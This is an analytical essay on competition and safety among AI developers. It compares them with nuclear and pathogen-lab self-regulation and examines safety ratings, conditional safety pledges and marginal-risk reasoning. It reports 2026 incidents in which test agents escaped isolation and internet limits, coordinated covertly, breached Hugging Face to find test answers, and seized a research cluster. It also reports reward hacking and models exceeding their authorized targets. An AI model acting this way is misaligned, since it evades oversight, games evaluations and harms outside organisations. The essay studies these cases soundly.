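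An inspector general investigated 16 cases at US federal laboratories after 2002, some involving repeat offenders, according to Federal News Network. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the programme that regulates dangerous pathogens, confirmed in CBS News' *CDC labs cited for mishandled bioterror germs* that it had received six sanctions over its own laboratories. These numbers are a reason not to assume that the most expert operator is also the safest, though they do not prove that the CDC is unusually careless, because a large institution has more opportunities to break the rules.

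One laboratory can also endanger others that are more careful. Klotz recounts how a Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years, believing the samples were dead. The recipients could have followed every rule for handling dead samples and still exposed their staff to anthrax.

Laboratories therefore seem to differ in safety, and some are repeat offenders, but these surveys do not show that a few laboratories cause most accidents. Under-reporting makes this harder to settle, because the least careful laboratories may also report the least. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that all such lists are incomplete, partly because they rely on self-reporting.

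### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) called it the worst accident in the history of commercial nuclear power. Later that year the American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, although no law required them to.

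Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, traces this decision to the Price-Anderson Act. Under this law, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, so a careless operator could cost the others a great deal of money. Operators also had reason to fear the political reaction to an accident. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, that accident led to more regulation and stricter enforcement, which affected careful plants too. Rees's book about the industry's response, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for this shared vulnerability.

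INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators to every American plant. These operators know where to look for problems, which Devanney considers their main advantage over government inspectors. INPO then rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer charges better-rated plants less. Membership is formally voluntary, but Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so in practice a plant cannot operate without joining.

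The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can also close a plant. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting its managers to fix the problems, so peer pressure had failed at the kind of plant where it was most needed.

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It also organizes peer reviews, but its members answer to different governments, so no single regulator can act against every plant that ignores its advice.

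The publisher of Rees's book calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. American reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced in 1980, and about 90% by the early 2000s. That figure mainly measures reliability, but a plant that runs without interruption has probably had fewer equipment failures and emergency shutdowns. No American plant has had as serious an accident since Three Mile Island.

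It is hard to know how much of this INPO achieved. Regulation became stricter in the same years, and every plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare. Serious accidents were also rare to begin with. Not everyone thought the plants had become safe enough. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the campaign group POGO accused the NRC of leaving some high-priority safety problems unresolved for nearly twenty years.

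### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies share some of this mutual dependence, because an accident at one could lead governments to restrict them all. But they don't have to pay for one another's accidents, and the experience of pathogen laboratories suggests that a shared danger doesn't produce enough caution unless the financial cost is shared too. Laboratories don't routinely test workers for infection, even though regular testing could protect everyone. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens after a worker catches a virus similar to early COVID-19 in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. In the simulation, weekly tests cut the chance of an outbreak of at least 50 people from 42% to between 20% and 30%. Laboratory managers worry about the cost and inconvenience of testing, and official risk assessments often focus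 on the danger to workers rather than to society. In Gan's model, each AI company similarly counts only part of the harm it could do.

Competition is also an obstacle to peer inspection in AI. American power companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they could reveal weaknesses to each other without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and inspectors from a rival could learn valuable secrets. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem but might know less about how the systems work.

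Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories also have many small accidents to learn from, though the counts can be hard to interpret. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports that exposures per 100 Canadian licences fell from 9.4 in 2018 to 3.7 in 2022. The rate was back up to 6.7 in 2024. AI companies have incidents too, but nobody knows how well these predict a catastrophe. A reactor runs for decades, so lessons about it stay useful, but an AI company may replace its best model within months, and the new one may fail in different ways.

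Nuclear power is also unusually hard to enter, because a company needs years of construction and a licence before it can run a reactor. Pathogen research has spread much further. Cohen and colleagues count 51 laboratories at the highest biosafety level in 2023, and at least thousands at the level below. Training a frontier AI model is expensive enough to keep the number of developers small, but copying a trained model costs little. A club of leading AI companies might therefore cover most frontier training but miss many of the people who later run and alter the models.

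AI differs most from nuclear power in how much damage an accident could do. After Three Mile Island, the other nuclear operators were still able to pay, learn and organize, and they created INPO only after that accident. A global AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to do the same, and no insurer could cover it. In this respect AI is closer to pathogen research, where the first serious failure could also be global.

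Finally, both older industries have a regulator that can stop an operator. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous pathogens in the United States, can suspend all of an institution's work with them if a violation creates an imminent danger, according to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. It rarely uses this power. In 2024 it carried out 196 inspections and suspended none of its 230 registered institutions. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* found that the program had not consistently referred violations for enforcement. The White House accord on AI is voluntary, so a body that relied on it, as some proposals to copy INPO might, could embarrass a careless developer but could not shut it down the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

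## Safety policies compared, and clauses that depend on rivals

People who grade AI developers rely mostly on what the companies publish or choose to tell them, whereas INPO's inspectors spend time inside a nuclear plant before they grade it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies in the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven researchers and governance experts graded them on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in the three domains closest to catastrophic risk.

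| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | No |
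| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

The scores are school grades, in which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, so Anthropic's score being eight times Mistral's doesn't mean that Mistral is eight times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Among nine developers, the worst accounts for more than half of the summed risk only if its risk is more than eight times the average of the others, and we can't tell from the grades whether it is. A poor grade also matters less if a company's models are too weak to do much damage.

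The companies' scores are closer together on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping very capable AI under control and their research on how to do it. None scored above D+, and six of the nine failed. If the reviewers are right, even the best-rated companies lack a convincing way to prevent loss of control, so that risk may come more from a problem they all share than from one careless company.

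### Grading documents and grading behaviour

Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The four companies that didn't answer hold the bottom four places. Not answering may be a sign of carelessness, but it also directly lowers a company's score and leaves the reviewers with less to credit. Mistral, which develops open-weight models, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

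The index gives some weight to conduct. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a published safety framework and scored higher than Alibaba Cloud on frameworks and risk assessment, but it ranked lower overall after failing on governance and current harms. The current harms domain includes safety benchmarks and the handling of serious incidents. The reviewers also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how their companies behaved. But the reviewers set their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they disagreed.

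Tests of the models themselves give different results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the risk of catastrophe varied this much, the worst developers would account for the large majority of the total risk.

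Google's newest models did best on another benchmark, which tests resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and an open-weight model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. One company can therefore rank near the bottom for one hazard and at the top for another, depending partly on which of its models the testers choose, so the least careful developer may differ from one kind of catastrophe to another.

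Behaviour tests can't show how well a company protects its weights, or what it does with a model before release. Another new rating, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), is even narrower, measuring how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get past refusals.

### What Anthropic used to promise

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. The gaps between companies therefore matter more than they would if the careful ones kept their standards regardless of the others. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before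 governments have put a durable replacement in place.

Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow, because the company publishes every version of its policy. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. A revision in October 2024 made the rules more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

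Version 3.0 replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately recommends more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For AI that could automate AI research, for example, it recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop even the best-resourced governments from stealing a model, but itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security.

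The timing of the change raises suspicion. Two weeks earlier, in a notice on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic loosened its promise just as the promise was about to become demanding, much as the students in the weakest-link experiments cut their effort once it had a cost.

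Anthropic's defence is that if one developer pauses, less careful ones could set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but Anthropic does not estimate how likely that outcome is. In Gan's model, one company's restraint lowered the total risk substantially even though its rivals kept racing. The model leaves out any influence a leading company has on its rivals' standards, which the company might lose by falling behind.

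### When Anthropic must still wait for safety

An appendix to the policy lists the situations in which competitors' behaviour obliges Anthropic to act. The two situations that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The last row of the table follows from the other three rows.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
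|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
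| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless | Nothing further | No |

One competitor with weak safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to wait in the second row, even if all the others are careful, so here the least careful developer does set a standard for another company. The lead in the first row is also hard to establish, because the top American companies are so close together.

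These clauses are no longer hypothetical, because Anthropic reported in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, at least based on the models it expects. The last row probably describes its current situation, unless it has private evidence that it has a long lead or that its rivals can show their own models are safe.

Conditional promises can do some good. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that slow down only if their rivals do can settle into lasting restraint. But those firms can see each other's progress, or at least discover it later. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about all its relevant competitors and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. So a rival that keeps its safety work secret affects Anthropic's obligations in much the same way as one that does no safety work.

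A careless rival can also be a reason for more protection. Anthropic recommends that the industry base its level of security on the strongest likely attackers outside any credible safety regime. Under this recommendation, companies inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, but everyone would need stronger security as more developers stayed outside it.

### What does not depend on rivals

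Anthropic still makes several commitments that don't depend on competitors. It will keep or strengthen its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters on requests and answers, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security controls. It will publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months, and will admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models pose a greater one. If a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the missing parts and publish an opinion.

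Most of these commitments require Anthropic to describe the risk but not to limit it. Anthropic also publishes its safety goals for the coming months, but it calls them goals, not hard commitments. It sometimes meets them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months ahead of target, the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined, and Anthropic made that comparison itself.

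Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, strengthening some safeguards and weakening others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising all regular staff a full copy of each Risk Report and promised one to at least 200 employees instead. The board must approve changes after consulting the trust, but no outside authority can block them.

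In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, doubts that disclosure can do much without a way to enforce it. He values the risk reports that companies have published, some of which embarrass the companies. But he can't see how to write a reporting rule that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic if it wanted to. He notes that Anthropic already has one document to satisfy California's AI safety law and a separate policy that it treats as its real one. He also thinks that AI companies have not given the evaluators working inside them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

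Anthropic's most cautious steps this year went beyond what its policy requires. Besides delaying its next model, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on later ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. The policy's clauses about competitors don't seem to have required either step. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

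The same freedom lets it resume whenever it likes. Amodei describes these measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalize over time. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognize that situation, or of why Amodei is confident that it hasn't already arisen.

### How other companies treat their rivals

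OpenAI had a clause about careless competitors before Anthropic's rewrite. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. It first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

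If a rival is careless, OpenAI's clause could allow it to weaken a safeguard it already had, whereas Anthropic's clause removes an obligation to delay until new safeguards are ready. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a real restriction, but the minimum it sets falls if the rival gets worse.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It recommended its protective measures to the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model reached the most serious risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. A model could therefore fall below that level because a rival's model offered the same help.

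xAI hardly needs such a clause. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds don't bind the company whatever its rivals do. Stronger frameworks have a related weakness. OpenAI's leaders can override its own safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of its executives.

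### If every company compares itself with the rest

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other companies' models already create. Anthropic describes the argument as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The argument has some merit, because if anyone can already download an equally capable model without filters, filters on a second model will stop few attackers. A company that ignored this might give up useful products for almost no gain in safety.

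The argument becomes much weaker if the models fail in different ways. Suppose someone who wants help with a weapon tries models from five companies. Four of the models each have a 1% chance of giving dangerous help, the fifth has a 20% chance, and the failures are independent. The careful companies then loosen their safeguards, one after another, to the level of the careless one.

| Companies that have matched the careless one | Chance that some model helps | Added by the latest company |
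|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | |
| One | 38% | 15 points |
| Two | 50% | 12 points |
| Three | 59% | 10 points |
| Four | 67% | 8 points |

The total nearly triples, even though no company becomes more dangerous than the careless one already was. Each change also makes the next look less harmful, and the last careful company can truthfully say that loosening its safeguards adds only about half as much risk as when the first company did it. A rule like OpenAI's, which requires a company to stay more protective than the rival, would slow this down but not stop it. If the four careful companies each stopped at a 10% chance, half the careless one's, the total would still reach 48%.

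The marginal-risk argument holds fully only if failures overlap completely, so that the fifth company's model would answer any request the other four would. The total then stays at 20%. In practice, failures probably overlap only in part, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on some others but not all. A company that relies on the argument should therefore have to show that its failures would overlap with its rivals', not just that a rival has weak safeguards.

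Even with complete overlap, "unavoidably" is accurate only for a company acting alone. If all five models would help the same attackers, each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, but withdrawing all five together would remove the danger.

Comparing each release with the current industry also lets the standard drift over time. Suppose a release is acceptable if it adds no more than half a percentage point to the existing risk. Five companies that each released four models a year could add up to ten points annually without breaking the rule, because every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which is based on what a team could do with a model that it could not have done with the best AI of 2023. But when the company decides whether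 to proceed after a model crosses a threshold, it can still take into account what its rivals have released since.

Anthropic sets conditions on using the marginal-risk argument. If it relies partly on that argument to go ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, its report must compare its safeguards with competitors' and explain what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need to approve it. These steps make it harder for Anthropic to fool itself, but they can't stop five companies from each approving a small increase in risk, because none of their boards is responsible for the total.

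Being better than one's rivals is also a low bar if the rivals are bad, and the highest grade any company got in the index was a C+. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will pull other companies upwards, and he now says this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. thezvi agrees, but considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and doubts that reaching it is worth a faster race to superintelligence.

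## Evidence on whether less safety work buys speed

In the simplest race models, a developer that adds a unit of safety gives up a unit of speed. If real safety work slows a developer much less than that, careless developers gain little speed by skipping it and are less likely to win. The pauses and delays of 2026 are some evidence on this, because several leading companies slowed part of their work and then went back to competing.

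### What safety work costs a developer

Safety work can take up computing power, staff and testing time, and a company may lose customers if its model refuses requests. Security rules also slow a company's own researchers. Companies have published few figures on these effects.

The most useful evidence concerns computing power. OpenAI monitors its most capable models during research for attempts to steal data or get around safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing (the computing that runs models) it monitors. For a company with a fixed number of chips, monitoring would therefore take one-sixth of the computing available for monitored inference and the monitoring combined. If the monitored inference had previously used half of all the company's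 computing, monitoring would take about 9% of the total.

The only clear figure on staff comes from Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that product teams stopped developing new features, and that Anthropic also gave security work to researchers who normally do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Most of the work this displaced was probably product work. Delaying features can disappoint customers without putting a company behind in capability, although the company may later have less money for research.

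OpenAI says tougher security in its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures. It moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so capability research probably waited longest.

Testing time is harder to isolate. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. It then slowed development and expanded testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The release began on 3 September, so this finding delayed it by at most 27 days, and OpenAI also used that time for security work. Testing may take longer in future. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable pre-release testing has become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests.

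The published figures on refusals measure their benefits but not their drawbacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the new safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, but it doesn't say how often or estimate how many customers it will lose as a result. At launch, it also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, which excluded some defenders who might have paid for it.

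### The pauses and delays of 2026

Halted training is the easiest cost to date, though companies rarely stop everything at once.

| Developer and step | Length | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some training of its latest models | Released Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks, longer for some work | Higher-risk training environments | Still at the front in September |
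| Meta, before mid-September | Several months | Release of its Muse agent | No clear change in position |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | A release planned for October | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic, from November | Six weeks or more for training | General release of new advanced models, and the next training run | Too early to tell |

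OpenAI's summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The company was responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to early signs of Astra's hacking ability. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, Mia Glaese, who leads alignment at OpenAI, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

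OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports the company's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. The pause would mostly have delayed later models, because Astra already existed when OpenAI paused and the large run was for future versions. Astra's reported lead therefore doesn't show that the pause had no effect on OpenAI's speed.

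OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders, both slowed down, so the fact that neither fell far behind the other is weak evidence about how far a company would fall behind if it slowed down alone. At first, only OpenAI appeared to have paused. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk assessment. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), this might put the two companies on different release schedules. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of it had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

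OpenAI's September suspension was broader. After an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept working. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. OpenAI therefore lost some of the work already put into that model as well as the 11 days.

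The two halts add up to 25 days, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead. They probably delayed the parts of the company that kept working by less than 25 days, and the parts that had to wait for new security by more. OpenAI also resumed training with a lasting ban on internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The ban could make it harder to train agents for tasks on the live web.

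### What GPT-6.1 and Muse add

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it after internal tests, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so they waited two to seven weeks longer for an improved model. OpenAI says the new version beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was clearly still competitive, although it may have chosen a comparison that suited it, and Anthropic's newest model at the time was Claude Mythos 5.2, not a Fable model.

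It had not lost its investors either. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Bloomberg doesn't connect the postponement with safety, so the delay isn't evidence that the pauses hurt the company.

Meta's delay was longer than OpenAI's two halts combined, but it is even harder to interpret. According to Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says the company held back Muse, a personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security. He doesn't say that Meta stopped training anything. A company can keep improving its next model while it delays a product, so it may lose customers without slowing its research much. Meta was also not in the lead, and a few months matter most to companies that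 are nearly level.

Anthropic's current pause could be a better test, because it started after OpenAI had resumed training and released a new model. If Anthropic is still level with OpenAI some months after it resumes training in January, that would be good evidence that one company can pause briefly without falling behind. If it has fallen behind, the pause will be one of several possible reasons.

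### Whether prevention would have saved time

OpenAI's summer halt may partly have resulted from too little safety work earlier. In "Path to Astra", the company says that the safeguards it already used in its products would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that leaves out existing safeguards to save time can lose that time later when something goes wrong.

However, prevention does not clearly save time overall. If monitoring uses one-sixth of the computing for a type of work, twelve weeks of monitoring use as much computing as a two-week halt would waste. Monitoring would therefore have to prevent about one such halt every twelve weeks to avoid a net loss of speed. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's escape quickly, but the company still suspended its work for 11 days. Better network security might have avoided the suspension and taken fewer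 resources to run, but building it contributed to the research delay in August.

So the strongest reason for monitoring is the harm it could prevent, much of which would fall on people outside the company. A developer that cared only about speed might reasonably monitor less and accept an occasional halt. It would also find fewer problems, and so have fewer reasons to stop.

### Careful companies have also led on capability

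The companies with the best safety ratings tend to be ahead, which is the opposite of what we would expect if safety work slowed developers down a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI, which got the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, are also the two most capable developers. Google, Meta and xAI are close behind them, and the Chinese developers are further back.

Eight of the nine graded companies fit into these three groups, while Mistral is hard to place. The eight form 21 pairs in which one company is ahead of the other on capability, and in 19 of those pairs the more capable company has the higher safety score. In both exceptions the more capable company is xAI, which scored below Z.ai and Alibaba on safety.

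This pattern makes it unlikely that careful companies usually fall far behind. It doesn't show that safety work has no effect on speed, because money, talent and size may explain why the same companies do more safety work and build leading models. A company with thousands of staff and billions of dollars can train a leading model and also employ people to test it, write policies and answer the institute's questions, but it might be further ahead if it dropped that safety work.

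Developers can also do more safety work because their models are more capable. A developer whose model cannot help anyone attack a well-defended network does not need OpenAI's strictest controls. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its highest category of cyber risk, which led to much of the new security. Leading companies also attract more attention from journalists and governments, which gives them more reason to publish their precautions. Companies score higher on the index when they publish more, so it may exaggerate how much more careful the leaders are.

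A fairer comparison would be between companies with similar budgets and experience but different safety standards. xAI comes closest, since it is near the frontier and received an F. It hasn't taken the lead, which is some evidence that carelessness alone is not enough to win. But it started years after OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it may be behind more because of its late start than because doing less safety work gained it little speed.

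### When safety helps a developer compete

Zuckerberg thinks that safety and speed conflict less than most people suppose. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he argues that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He adds that companies face large legal claims if their models cause harm. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also expects market pressure to hold companies accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Both men use the argument to oppose calls for an industry-wide slowdown or new rules, and both run companies that would lose from either.

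The argument is still partly right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as both the most intelligent and the most aligned in the world, and tells users they can delegate work to it with greater confidence. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. A business that lets an agent work alone for hours will pay for that improvement. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what it had done. Both are faults in a product as well as risks to the public.

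Whether racing makes developers careless is easier to judge from precautions that don't also improve performance. Competition already rewards the ones that do, but a developer that cared only about winning would neglect the rest. For example, a developer loses customers if its agent deletes their files. But if a model helps one user in a million make a weapon, the other users probably won't notice until it is too late. They also can't see whether a developer protects its weights from theft or monitors its unreleased models during training.

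Legal claims don't close this gap for the worst cases, because no company could pay the damages from a global catastrophe. The market also rewards models that seem reliable, and a misaligned system that behaves well in testing would seem reliable until its goals favored behaving differently.

### Which precautions slow a developer down

Training a model to follow instructions, stay within its authorization and report honestly on its work probably slows a developer down only a little overall. The training takes effort, but customers trust the resulting model with longer tasks, and the developer's own researchers can use it more safely. Basic network security probably also slows a company down only a little if the company builds it early, before an accident forces it to stop and move its work.

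Monitoring research models, restricting their internet access, halting training and waiting for stronger evidence of alignment all take time or computing power away from capability research. Refusing legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones reduces revenue, which slows research only if the company then has less to spend on it. Delaying the release of a finished product has a similar effect, unless the company also delays training its successor.

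By a rough calculation, a careless rival might gain nearly two months. If monitoring takes 9% of a company's computing power and progress is proportional to computing power, monitoring delays the company by about 33 days a year. Adding OpenAI's 25 days of halted training makes 58 days. This probably overstates the delay from monitoring and halts, because other research continued during the halts and extra computing power brings diminishing returns. But it leaves out staff time and delays from security work, for which OpenAI and Anthropic have published no totals.

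A gain of two months a year is enough to change the order of the leading American companies, but it is much less useful to a developer further behind. A careless company starting six months behind, with the same resources and methods as the leader, would need about three years to catch up by skipping these precautions. It could catch up much sooner by copying the leader's methods or stealing its model weights.

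## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about careful and careless developers

Much of the security work that slowed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The table lists the best-known cases. They are case reports, so they can show how a precaution failed at one developer but not how often precautions fail.

| Developer | Whose systems its models entered | What failed | How the public learned |
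|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, July | Isolation and monitoring of a test | Hugging Face reported a break-in, then OpenAI took responsibility |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | Isolation of a contractor's tests | Anthropic announced it |
| Meta | One company | Isolation of the same contractor's tests | A news site reported it and Meta confirmed it |
| Google | Three companies, May | Isolation of the same contractor's tests | A newspaper asked and Google confirmed it |
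| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | Control over what its agents did online | Australia's prime minister announced it |

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared their discoveries and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

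OpenAI had chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant these observations were, and the tests resumed after a repair. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though that version may benefit from hindsight.

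Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, the same day the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

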